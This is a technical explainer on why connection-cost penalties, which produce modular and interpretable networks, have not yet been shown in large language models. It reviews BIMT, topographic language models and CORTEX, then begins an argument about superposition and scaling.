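# Why locality and connection-cost penalties have not been shown at language-model scale

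## What a connection-cost penalty is and what it did in small networks

A connection-cost penalty is an extra term in a neural network's training objective. It penalizes every connection between two neurons, and more heavily the farther apart they are in a layout the researcher has chosen. Networks trained with this penalty tend to end up with few long connections and with visible clusters of neurons, or modules, that handle separate parts of a task. The idea comes from neuroscience. A long nerve fiber uses energy, takes up room and delays the signal, which may be part of the reason brains have specialized regions. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, adopted the idea because a network divided into modules should be easier to study.

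The method has worked in networks small enough to train on a laptop. As of December 2026, no published run has shown it working in a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. There are several possible explanations. The penalty might harm a large model more than a small one, or require too much computation. The architecture of language models might not suit a spatial layout. The resulting modules might explain too little to justify using the penalty. Or the few organizations with enough hardware might never have tried it.

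### Weights, losses and modules

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which holds a number called its activation. To compute a neuron's activation, the network multiplies each activation in the previous layer by the weight of its connection to that neuron, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The further a weight is from zero, whether positive or negative, the more strongly one neuron affects the other.

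Training begins with random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, calculates how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, repeating this for thousands or millions of steps. A language model's loss measures how poorly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word.

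Regularization adds a second term to the loss that depends on the weights and not on the data. In L1 regularization, this term is the sum of the weights' absolute values multiplied by a constant. It pushes large and small weights toward zero with equal strength, so weights that contribute little to the predictions shrink to almost nothing and the network becomes sparse. A connection-cost penalty is a form of L1 regularization that penalizes a weight more when the neurons it connects are farther apart.

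A module is a group of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones to the rest. Suppose a million weights connect two neighboring layers of 1,000 neurons each, and any weight might matter to any behavior. If the layers split into ten isolated modules, each with 100 neurons per layer, only 100,000 weights remain, and an investigator can study them one module of 10,000 at a time. The investigator can also test a guess about a module by switching it off and seeing which ability disappears. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, argue that modules are a better unit of explanation than single neurons, because large networks have too many neurons to go through and a neuron seldom means anything on its own.

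Superposition is one reason single neurons mean so little. A network can represent a feature, such as the presence of French text, as a direction in activation space, and it can represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that aren't perpendicular. For example, three features can share two dimensions at angles of 120 degrees. Reading one feature then picks up some interference from the other two, which does little harm if the three seldom occur together. But each neuron helps represent several unrelated features, so sorting neurons into groups does not automatically separate the features.

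Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, for each token in the text. Every layer has two parts that read from the stream and add their results back to it. Attention moves information between tokens, so that a pronoun, for example, can pick up information from the name it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the kind described above that processes each token's vector separately.

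### From short connections to evolved modules

In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) simulated learning systems with a built-in preference for short connections. The systems tended to break tasks into subtasks, and their units came to respond to limited regions of the input, much as neurons do in the brain's sensory maps.

*Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) raised doubts about how general this was, though it varied the training loss and did not penalize connection length. Bullinaria evolved populations of 200 small networks that had to report which of nine patterns appeared on a 5 × 5 grid, and where. When the networks learned by minimizing squared error, evolution favored designs with separate neurons for "what" and "where". When they minimized cross-entropy, the loss used in language models, the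 designs that evolved were completely non-modular and learned faster. The result is weak evidence against a bias toward short connections, and fairly good evidence that modules do not reliably appear without one. Bullinaria's later *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* describes another set of simulations in which no modules emerged until connection lengths were limited and the output neurons for the two tasks were placed well apart. It also cautions that the structure that emerges under such a limit may be only the best the limit allows, rather than a good design in its own right.

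The cleanest early experiment is by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Their networks had to decide whether certain patterns were present on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". Each network had at most 129 weights and biases, and evolved through random mutation and selection rather than gradient descent. In one condition, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, it also favored a low connection cost, which in this study was the summed squared length of all connections.

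After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The score, known as Q, measures how far the share of connections inside modules exceeds what chance would produce, using the split into modules that makes this excess largest. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with a cost and in none of the runs without one. The cost also improved performance. The median network with a cost answered every pattern correctly, compared with 98% for the median network without one. When Clune and colleagues changed the question to whether a pattern was present on either side, the networks that had evolved under a cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

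In the same study, a cost that counted connections but ignored their length worked about as well, so sparsity alone may produce much of the modularity. The cost also raised modularity on a task with no separable parts, where the answer depended on all the pixels together, so modules in a network don't prove that the task divides the same way. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, later found that a connection cost also makes evolved networks hierarchical, with modules inside modules.

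### How brain-inspired modular training works

Evolution by random mutation is far too slow for large networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, applied the connection-cost idea to gradient descent and called the method brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). In an ordinary network, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, changes neither the predictions nor the usual regularization terms. A neuron's position within its layer therefore has no meaning, and training has no reason to place related neurons near each other. BIMT gives position a meaning in three steps.

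The first step assigns coordinates. Neurons in one layer sit in a row, evenly spaced along a line of length A, and successive rows lie a distance y\* apart. Neuron number j in a layer of n neurons has the horizontal position x = A·j/n. The length of a connection between neurons at x and x′ in neighboring layers is

d = |x − x′| + y\*

The second step adds the connection cost to the training loss:

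total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ d·|w|

The sum runs over all weights w, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Biases get a similar penalty, with y\* as their length. If A = 0, all the neurons in a row share one position, so every connection has length y\* and the penalty reduces to L1 regularization. If A > 0, gradient descent on the penalty pulls each weight toward zero with strength λ·d. A connection keeps a nonzero weight only if shrinking that weight would raise the prediction loss faster than it lowers the penalty, so a connection four times as long has to reduce the prediction loss four times as much per unit of weight.

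Gradient descent alone often gets stuck. Two neurons that work closely together may start at opposite ends of their rows, and gradient descent could move one only by building a copy elsewhere while dismantling the original. The third step therefore moves neurons directly. Every S training steps, the algorithm scores each neuron's importance by summing the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the k highest-scoring neurons in a layer, it tries a swap with every other neuron in that layer and makes the one that lowers the connection cost most, if any does. The weights move with the neurons, so the network computes the same function as before. Trying only pairwise swaps for k neurons is a shortcut, since even a layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orderings.

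Liu and colleagues set S to 200 and k to 6 or 30. On several tasks they also varied λ over the run, so that the penalty was weak at first, ten times stronger in the middle, and weak again at the end.

### A worked example

In a small example, two rows have four neurons each, a1 to a4 below and b1 to b4 above. With A = 4 and y\* = 1, the neurons in each row have horizontal positions 1, 2, 3 and 4. Five weights are nonzero. The strongest connects a1 to b4, at opposite ends of the rows, and the next strongest connects a4 to b1.

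Neuron b4 has an importance score of 2.0, tied for the highest in its row. Swapping it with b2 would lower the total connection cost from 17 to 15, swapping it with b3 would lower it to 16, and swapping it with b1 would lower it to 7, so the algorithm swaps b4 with b1.

| Connection | Size of weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1–b4 | 2.0 | 4 | 8.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
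| a4–b1 | 1.5 | 4 | 6.0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a2–b1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| a2–b2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| a3–b3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | | 17.0 | | 7.0 |

Plain L1 regularization depends only on the sizes of the weights, which sum to 6.0 in both arrangements, so its penalty is the same for both. The exchange also changes how strongly the connection-cost penalty pulls individual weights toward zero during gradient descent. The pull on the strong a1–b4 weight drops from 4λ to λ, which makes that weight much easier to keep, while the pull on the weak a2–b1 weight rises from 2λ to 3λ. If training then removes the weak weight, four separate pairs of neurons remain, each a tiny module.

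### Results on small tasks

Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on eight small problems. In three, a network had to reproduce formulas with a known structure. In one of these, the outputs depended on separate inputs; in another, they shared intermediate results; and in the third, the network had to compute an inner quantity first. The other five problems were separating two interlocking crescents of points ("two moons"), adding modulo 59, composing permutations of four objects, solving a small regression problem with a transformer, and recognizing handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset.

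The structure was often visible to the naked eye. For the formulas with separate inputs, the network split into two parallel parts, each connected to the correct pair of inputs. In the permutation task, only nine neurons stayed active in the input representation, which matches the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrices used to describe the same group. The network for modular addition formed three modules, and removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This drop is consistent with each module supplying part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to majority voting, but a true majority vote among three modules would still work with one removed.

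The journal version of *Seeing Is Believing* (December 2023), by the same three authors, averages results over five random starting points and adds a comparison with L1 regularization alone. The first three columns of numbers below show the loss or accuracy, and the last three show the modularity score Q.

| Task | No penalty | L1 only | BIMT | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 only | Q, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
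| Formulas, separate inputs (loss) | 5.2 × 10⁻³ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Formulas, shared parts (loss) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Formula, inner quantity (loss) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two moons (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
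| Permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Transformer regression (loss) | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

BIMT produced the highest modularity on every task and barely reduced accuracy on the classification tasks. The digit network lost 0.3 percentage points on average, about the size of the variation between runs; the original preprint reported a slightly larger drop, from 98.5% to 98.0%. The loss rose more on the formula tasks. On the formula with an inner quantity, it went from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³, roughly elevenfold, while L1 alone raised it by half. The fit was still good in absolute terms. The increase looks large as a ratio because a network can reproduce a noiseless formula almost perfectly, so the loss without the penalty was already close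 to zero. A language model's loss never comes near zero, because text can't be fully predicted, so these ratios are little guide to how much the penalty would raise it.

The comparison with L1 also shows roughly how much of the modularity comes from distance and how much from sparsity. On the formulas and modular addition, L1 alone produced about 70 to 80% of the gain in Q, consistent with what Clune and colleagues found when they only counted connections. On the digits and in the transformer, L1 had little or no effect, and nearly all the gain came from distance and swapping. The table includes only one setting of each method, so a differently tuned L1 penalty might have closed some of the gap.

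The transformer is the closest of these experiments to a language model, but it was far smaller and its task involved no language. It had two layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and a single attention head. With an MLP of the usual width, a transformer of that shape has about 25,000 weights, while current language models have billions. It was given one example of a number x and its multiple y = w·x, then a new x, and had to infer w and predict the new y. To apply BIMT, Liu and colleagues removed the transformer's normalization layers and restricted which neurons could trade places. The penalty roughly doubled both the loss and the modularity score, but the resulting modularity score of 0.16 was the lowest that BIMT reached on any of the eight tasks.

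Every experiment ran on the processor of an Apple M1 computer, usually in minutes and never in more than two hours. Liu and colleagues described their tasks as toy problems and wrote that it was "still unclear whether this method remains effective for larger-scale problems". They left large language models to future work, including possibly applying BIMT to a model that has already had ordinary training. The journal version lists scalability and sensitivity as the two main concerns. On modular addition, changing the starting weights by one part in a million noticeably changed the final wiring, although the overall tree shape survived. Liu and colleagues suspected that larger networks would need an explicit hierarchy as well as modules.

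### Recurrent networks and game-playing agents

Later work extended the method to other kinds of network without making them much bigger. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used a recurrent network, which feeds its own activations back into itself at each time step. They arranged 400 neurons on a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network on 20 simple tasks modeled on animal experiments. About 100 neurons remained important, and neurons with similar functions ended up next to each other. To test whether this clustering could be due to chance, they shuffled the positions of the important neurons 10,000 times. The BIMT network was clearly more clustered than its shuffled versions, but networks trained with L1 or no regularization were not. BIMT also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than L1 in this setup, but the two performed similarly when the neurons were arranged in a line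 or the number of tasks rose to 84.

Soligo and colleagues applied the penalty to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Their agents moved through grids at most four squares wide, controlled by networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They used a logarithmic variant of the penalty that favors sparsity more strongly, and it split the networks into one module per axis of movement. They then tested the modules by overwriting their weights. Disabling one module in a three-dimensional grid cut forward and backward moves by 83%, and disabling another in a different task cut up and down moves by 95%. This is stronger evidence than a picture of the wiring because it ties a cluster of weights to a specific behavior.

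At the point where modules emerged, the agents' average reward had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in two environments with moving obstacles, but by only 0.8% in one where the agent had to reach the correct key. Training took 17% longer on average. In the video game Pong, the network formed only one sparse module, but the remaining connections still showed that the agent relied heavily on its opponent's position, and so would have been vulnerable to an opponent that played differently. Soligo and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and leave more complex environments and architectures to future research.

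## How close language models have come to such a penalty

Researchers have trained language models whose units have positions on a grid, and others whose parts specialize in different subjects. The experiments closest to a connection-cost penalty limit which connections exist, reward neighboring units for behaving alike, or control which parts of the model learn from which texts. No published run adds such a penalty to the training loss.

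Work on distance penalties continues in other kinds of network. The networks in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) can learn positions for their neurons during training. One version uses a distance-weighted L1 penalty like BIMT's. Because the neurons move, training divides all distances by their mean to keep the penalty's overall strength steady. The penalty acts only on the weights, so it never brings connected neurons closer together, as BIMT's neuron swaps can. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) compares eleven variants of a recurrent network, some of which penalize distance using the coordinates of real neurons.

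*Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) introduces LeWi, which limits connection length with a cutoff instead of a penalty. Each neuron has a short list of learned coordinates, and a connection is active only while its two neurons are within a fixed radius of each other. Gradient descent adjusts these coordinates to improve predictions, so the method needs no swaps.

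### Connection length, similar neighbors and subject modules

A topographic loss is a training term that makes neighboring units on a grid behave alike. Unlike a connection cost, it ignores the length of connections. (A unit is any single number in a layer's output.)

A topographic loss and a connection-length penalty can give opposite results. Suppose two neighboring neurons both take strong input from the same ten neurons at the far end of the layer below. They respond identically, so the topographic loss doesn't penalize them, yet all twenty connections are about as long as the layout allows. Suppose instead that each takes input only from the neuron directly beneath it, and those lower neurons carry unrelated signals. The connections are then as short as possible, but the topographic loss is high because the neighbors respond differently.

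Neurons that work together tend to respond alike, so placing similar neurons side by side usually shortens the wiring. In *TopoLM*, Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024) describe similarity between neighbors as an efficiently computable proxy for wiring length. But a network can satisfy a topographic loss while keeping all its connections.

A training method can divide a model by subject without giving any neuron a position. For example, it can make some weights learn mainly from legal text and others mainly from computer code.

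Weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are exactly zero, are sparse like BIMT networks, but their sparsity does not depend on the distance between neurons. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as less capable and hard to scale. Sparsity alone does not make wiring local. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), an L1 penalty reduced about 80% of a small network's input weights to zero, but its neurons still had broad, overlapping sets of inputs.

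### Local wiring inside attention

The first language model with a spatial layout restricted its wiring directly. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025), first presented at a workshop in 2024, changed the attention in a transformer. Ordinary attention computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It scores how much one token should draw on another by multiplying each entry of the first token's query by the matching entry of the second token's key and adding the products. It then combines the values according to these scores, and an output matrix mixes the entries of the combined vector before the result enters the residual stream.

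Topoformer arranges the entries of these vectors on a square grid and makes two changes. The first, spatial querying, multiplies each key entry by the sum of all the query entries within a circle around its position. The second, spatial reweighting, removes every weight of the output matrix that joins positions farther apart than a set radius. The full operation is

attention = softmax(Q·M·Kᵀ / √d) · V · W_local

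where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, M is a matrix of zeros and ones that marks nearby pairs, and W_local is the output matrix without its long connections. The softmax function turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one.

Only spatial reweighting makes wiring more local. Ordinary attention already pairs each key entry with a single query entry, so spatial querying adds pairings instead of removing them. Spatial querying also pools neighboring query entries, which encourages them to be similar.

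Spatial reweighting is equivalent to a connection penalty that is zero inside the radius and infinite outside it. Unlike BIMT's penalty, this hard limit can't show which long connections improve a language model's predictions enough to be worth keeping.

Binhuraib and colleagues first trained one-layer models to decide whether movie reviews were positive or negative. An ordinary model reached 83% accuracy, one with spatial querying reached 81%, and one with both changes reached 75%. They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, for 12 hours on books and Wikipedia. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the average scores were 78.1 for an ordinary BERT, 76.9 for one with a single attention head per layer, and 75.3 for Topoformer, which also has a single head. Giving up multiple heads lowered the average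 by 1.2 points, and the spatial changes lowered it by about another 1.6. Most tasks changed by a point or so, but the score for judging how similar two sentences are fell from 82.1 to 75.1.

The trained model had smooth maps on its grids, with regions that responded more strongly to sentences about living things, for example. Part of this smoothness comes from the starting weights. In preliminary experiments, Binhuraib and colleagues needed large, positive initial weights in the output matrix to get a clear layout. Adjacent units add up nearly the same neighborhood, so when the weights are positive, the units will resemble each other. The MLPs, which do much of a transformer's computation, had no spatial restriction.

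### Neighbors that respond alike

TopoLM is the best-documented attempt to train a next-token predictor with a spatial term in its loss. It follows the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with about 124 million weights, and has 12 layers with 16 attention heads each. Rathi and colleagues widened the residual stream slightly, to 784 dimensions, so that each attention and MLP output fills a 28 × 28 grid.

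For each of these grids, training measures how strongly every pair of units correlates across a batch of text. It compares these correlations with the inverse distances between the units, which are large for close neighbors and small for distant pairs. The spatial loss of grid k is

SL_k = ½ · (1 − corr(r_k, d_k))

where r_k lists the correlations between pairs of units, d_k lists the inverse distances of the same pairs, and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two lists. The loss is 0 when similarity follows closeness perfectly, ½ when the two are unrelated, and 1 when nearby units are systematically the least alike. The total training loss is

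total loss = prediction loss + Σ α_k · SL_k

with α_k = 2.5 for every grid. A grid of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so the procedure samples five small neighborhoods per grid at each step instead of using them all. Each neighborhood covers at most 11 × 11 units.

TopoLM's spatial loss includes no weights, and connections between its layers have no length. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions separately for each grid, because otherwise the model could satisfy the loss by passing one spatial pattern up through all its layers. A position on one grid therefore has no relation to the same position on the next. They list the lack of a single continuous tissue as a limitation of TopoLM as a model of the brain. Anyone calculating a connection cost for TopoLM would also first have to invent a layout shared by all the grids.

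Rathi and colleagues trained TopoLM and an otherwise identical model with α_k = 0 on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, for five days on four A100 graphics processors. TopoLM's final validation loss, measured on held-out text, was 3.075 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 2.966 for the ordinary model. This gap of 0.109 raises perplexity, the exponential of the loss, from about 19.4 to 21.7. A perplexity of 21.7 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 21.7 equally likely tokens.

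Other tests gave mixed results. On BLiMP, which checks whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, TopoLM scored 0.71 and the ordinary model 0.76. On GLUE, after additional training on each task, TopoLM scored 0.68 and the ordinary model 0.65. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial loss may have reduced overfitting during this training. They conclude that the layout comes at "virtually no cost to performance", which fits the GLUE scores better than it fits the 11.5% increase in perplexity.

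The penalty made units cluster by whether they preferred verbs or nouns. On a standard measure of spatial clustering that runs from −1 to 1, TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model 0.11. Rathi and colleagues chose a penalty strength of 2.5 after an extensive search. Lower values produced too little spatial organization, and higher ones damaged both task performance and the model's representations. The researchers report the loss only at 2.5, so we can't tell how quickly the gap with the ordinary model grows as the penalty gets stronger.

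The gap is also a poor guide to the effect of a connection cost. TopoLM keeps all its connections but discourages neighboring units from responding differently. A connection cost would remove many connections, which could hurt prediction more, but it would let neighboring units respond as differently as the task requires.

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, applied a topographic loss to weights instead of activations. Their method, TopoLoss, takes the first weight matrix of each MLP and arranges its output neurons on a two-dimensional sheet. Each input unit then has its own map, showing the strength of its connection to every neuron on the sheet. The method blurs each map by shrinking it threefold in both directions and enlarging it again, then rewards the map for resembling its blurred copy:

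TopoLoss = −(1/N) · Σ (C_i · C′_i) / (‖C_i‖ ‖C′_i‖)

total loss = prediction loss + τ · TopoLoss

Here C_i is one map, C′_i is its blurred copy, N is the number of maps, and τ sets the strength. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two maps have the same pattern.

This formula uses the weights but does not penalize their size. Doubling every weight would double a connection cost but leave TopoLoss unchanged, because cosine similarity ignores overall size. The formula also gives positions only to the output neurons, so the connections have no defined length, and rearranging the input units does not change the loss.

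Deb and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, each with about 125 million weights, and varied τ, the strength of TopoLoss. They trained GPT-Neo models on Wikipedia with τ at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50, and NanoGPT models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text with τ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 50. On BLiMP, they describe the GPT-Neo models as comparable to the version without TopoLoss and the NanoGPT models as close to it. The effect of a high τ is clearer in their image-recognition networks, where the accuracy of a standard network fell by 25% from its baseline at τ = 50, so they expect a trade-off when τ is too high. They report an overhead of 1–2% in preliminary tests, expect no difficulty in scaling up, and leave larger models such as LLaMA to future work.

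TopoLoss made the models easier to compress. Deb and colleagues reduced the resolution of the maps in a GPT-Neo model until 80% of the weights in the maps' matrices were gone. This cut the whole model from 125.6 million weights to 102.3 million, and performance held up well at high values of τ. The result follows fairly directly from the loss, since a map that already resembles its blurred copy loses little at lower resolution. The models also tolerated the removal of their smallest weights better than ordinary ones did. This tolerance is the closest any of these topographic language models comes to the sparse wiring that a connection cost produces, but the researchers removed the weights after training and chose them by size rather than connection length.

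Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, asked whether such a layout helps interpretability. They trained small image transformers with a penalty of the same name but a different formula, the summed squared difference between the weights of adjacent units. At the highest penalty strength, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. For each type of image, they picked the 16 most active units and replaced their activations with those from another image. This changed the output 2.79 times as much as replacing 16 random units, compared with 1.68 times in models trained without the penalty. However, the 16 units were only 6% closer together than in the models without the penalty, so they hardly formed a compact region. Individual units were also no more selective. Ranka and colleagues name language models as a natural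 next step.

### Modules by subject

Modular training has been applied to much larger language models than topographic training has, by dropping the spatial layout. In *CORTEX*, Meng, Tang and Wong (2026) sort the weights of an ordinary transformer into modules according to the subjects those weights learn from. They tested the method on a model with 160 million weights and on Alibaba's open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which have about 8 billion and 32 billion weights.

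CORTEX first cuts the weight matrices into groups, each covering one attention head or 128 neurons of an MLP. Every group has seven assignment shares that add up to one: one for a shared module and one for each of six subject modules. All seven start at 1/7. During training, CORTEX calculates a separate gradient for each subject, using only texts with that subject's label, and adjusts the shares by two rules:

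- A group's share in the shared module tends to rise if the different subjects push its weights in similar directions.
- Its share in a subject module tends to rise if that subject accounts for much of the total push on the group and pushes in a different direction from the others.

The shares then control how much the group learns from each subject. If G_k is the gradient from subject k, π_k is that subject's fraction of the training mixture, and η is the step size, the change to the group's weights is

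change = −η · Σ π_k · (s_shared + s_k) · G_k

Suppose a group has a share of 0.85 in the mathematics module, 0.05 in the shared module and 0.02 in each of the other five. It therefore learns from mathematics texts at 0.90 of the normal strength and from texts on every other subject at 0.07. The weights gradually specialize, but CORTEX adds no penalty to the prediction loss and removes no connections. After training, the model runs exactly like an ordinary transformer.

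The 160-million-weight model learned six artificial tasks, such as reversing a string of digits or adding two numbers. It gave exactly the right answer 97.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.1% for the same model trained normally. Meng and colleagues further trained the two existing Qwen3 models on 240,000 samples of general text, code, mathematics, biomedicine, law and reasoning. Averaged over the six subjects, the loss with CORTEX was 1.730 for Qwen3-8B and 1.479 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 1.868 and 1.608 with ordinary training. Random, fixed assignments of groups to subjects did worse than ordinary training in both models, so the improvement depends on which groups learn which subjects, not just on separating the gradients.

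Removing a subject module also mainly affected that module's own subject. In Qwen3-32B, it raised the loss on that subject by 0.166 nats on average and the loss on the other subjects by 0.006. In Qwen3-8B, the increases were 0.156 and 0.011. As a control, the researchers shuffled the assignments in Qwen3-8B and removed the same overall amount of weight, and the damage was much less specific to the subject.

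CORTEX is therefore strong evidence that a language model with tens of billions of weights can have modules without predicting worse. The evidence covers only a short stretch of additional training, on at most 184 million tokens, not the original training on a vast body of text. Each training step took 18–24% longer, and memory use per processor rose by 46–130%.

None of this involves locality. The rules for assigning groups don't use distances, and a module can include groups from any layer. Removing a module shows what it contributes, but the connections between modules remain in place, whereas in a BIMT network the surviving connections would separate a module from the rest.

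CORTEX also needs training text labeled by subject. It has one module for each label, assigned from the start. BIMT, by contrast, separated the two formulas in its toy task without labels. If legal and biomedical texts relied on the same machinery for handling citations, CORTEX could put that machinery in the shared module but could not give it a module of its own. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less accurate when subjects overlap or labels are noisy.

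A different approach reduces the number of connections, counting one between the first and last layers the same as one between neighboring layers. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which cites BIMT as related work, concentrates one chosen behavior of a trained language model into a small circuit. The method ranks the connections between attention heads and MLPs by their importance to that behavior and cuts the weakest. It then trains a small set of added weights so that the pruned model reproduces the original model's predictions. It keeps a cut only if accuracy on the behavior falls by no more than 5 percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Across four behaviors and eight models, up to Qwen3-4B with its 43,993 candidate connections, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those found by the strongest published method that doesn't change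 the weights.

Another study rewarded clusterability, the share of squared weight that lies inside modules, in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models. Again, the reward did not depend on distance.

### The attempts compared

In the last column, a positive number of nats means the method's predictions were worse than those from ordinary training. GLUE and BLiMP scores cannot be converted into nats.

| Model | Size | Training | What the method penalized or controlled | Cost |
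|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topoformer, by Binhuraib and colleagues | 16-layer BERT with one head per layer | From scratch | No penalty; a hard limit on connection length in one attention matrix per layer | GLUE 75.3, against 76.9 with one ordinary head |
| TopoLM, by Rathi and colleagues | GPT-2-small style, 12 layers | From scratch | Neighboring units with dissimilar activations | +0.109 nats |
| TopoNets, by Deb and colleagues | GPT-Neo and NanoGPT, 125 million weights each | From scratch | Neighboring neurons with dissimilar incoming weights | BLiMP comparable or close to baseline |
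| CORTEX, by Meng and colleagues | 160 million weights | From scratch, on artificial tasks | No penalty; how much each group of weights learns from each subject | None; exact answers rose from 90.1% to 97.6% |
| CORTEX | Qwen3-8B | Further training of an existing model | As above | −0.138 nats |
| CORTEX | Qwen3-32B | Further training of an existing model | As above | −0.130 nats |
| Circuit Condensation, by Senthil Kumar | Eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned for one behavior at a time | Number of connections between components | Perplexity increase capped at 5%, or about +0.05 nats |
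| Clusterability study | GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma | See the fourth explanation | Weight between modules, at any distance | See the fourth explanation |
| Any language model with a connection cost | No published run | – | Size of each weight times its length | Unknown |

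## The first explanation: modules leave less room for superposition

A connection-cost penalty may harm a language model more than a toy network because the language model depends more on superposition. The networks in the BIMT experiments were trained on small tasks and had few features to represent. A language model has to represent a vocabulary of 50,000 or more tokens, along with more abstract concepts, in a residual stream that often has only a few thousand dimensions. If a penalty confines each feature to one module, the features in that module have to share a much smaller space. They then overlap and interfere with each other more, which makes the model's predictions worse.

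### How loss depends on width

The best evidence that crowding matters comes from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. (Ziming Liu also led the work on BIMT.) They trained a toy model to compress lists of features and reconstruct them. Each list has n entries, most of them zero. The model squeezes the list x into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

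h = Wᵀ·x

y = ReLU(W·h + b)

Each row of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between y and x.

Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition by changing how strongly training shrinks or grows the rows of W. With weak superposition, the model represents the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest. Its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur, so the benefit of extra width varies with the data. With strong superposition, the model represents every feature using overlapping directions, and its loss falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. At the same width, models with stronger superposition had lower loss.

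The 1/m rule follows from geometry. If only feature j is present, the model's estimate of feature i is off by the overlap between the two features' directions, so the squared error is the squared overlap. When there are many more than m unit vectors in m dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least about 1/m. The toy model's most common features came close to this limit, so doubling the width roughly halved the error.

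Liu, Liu and Gore then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the language-model head, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with

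loss = C / m^α + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. The fitted exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's value of 1. From the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

They suggest that encouraging superposition could help smaller models match larger ones, whereas a penalty that produces modules discourages superposition. Sixteen equal modules in a model of width 4,096 have only 256 dimensions each. In the worst case, the features present in a text would all have to fit in one module, as if the whole model were 256 dimensions wide. With an exponent of 0.91, the part of the loss that depends on width would be about 12 times as large. The penalty might do harm even before any modules form, because a connection cost shrinks weights, and in the toy model strong weight decay (a training rule that steadily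 shrinks all weights) removed most of the superposition.

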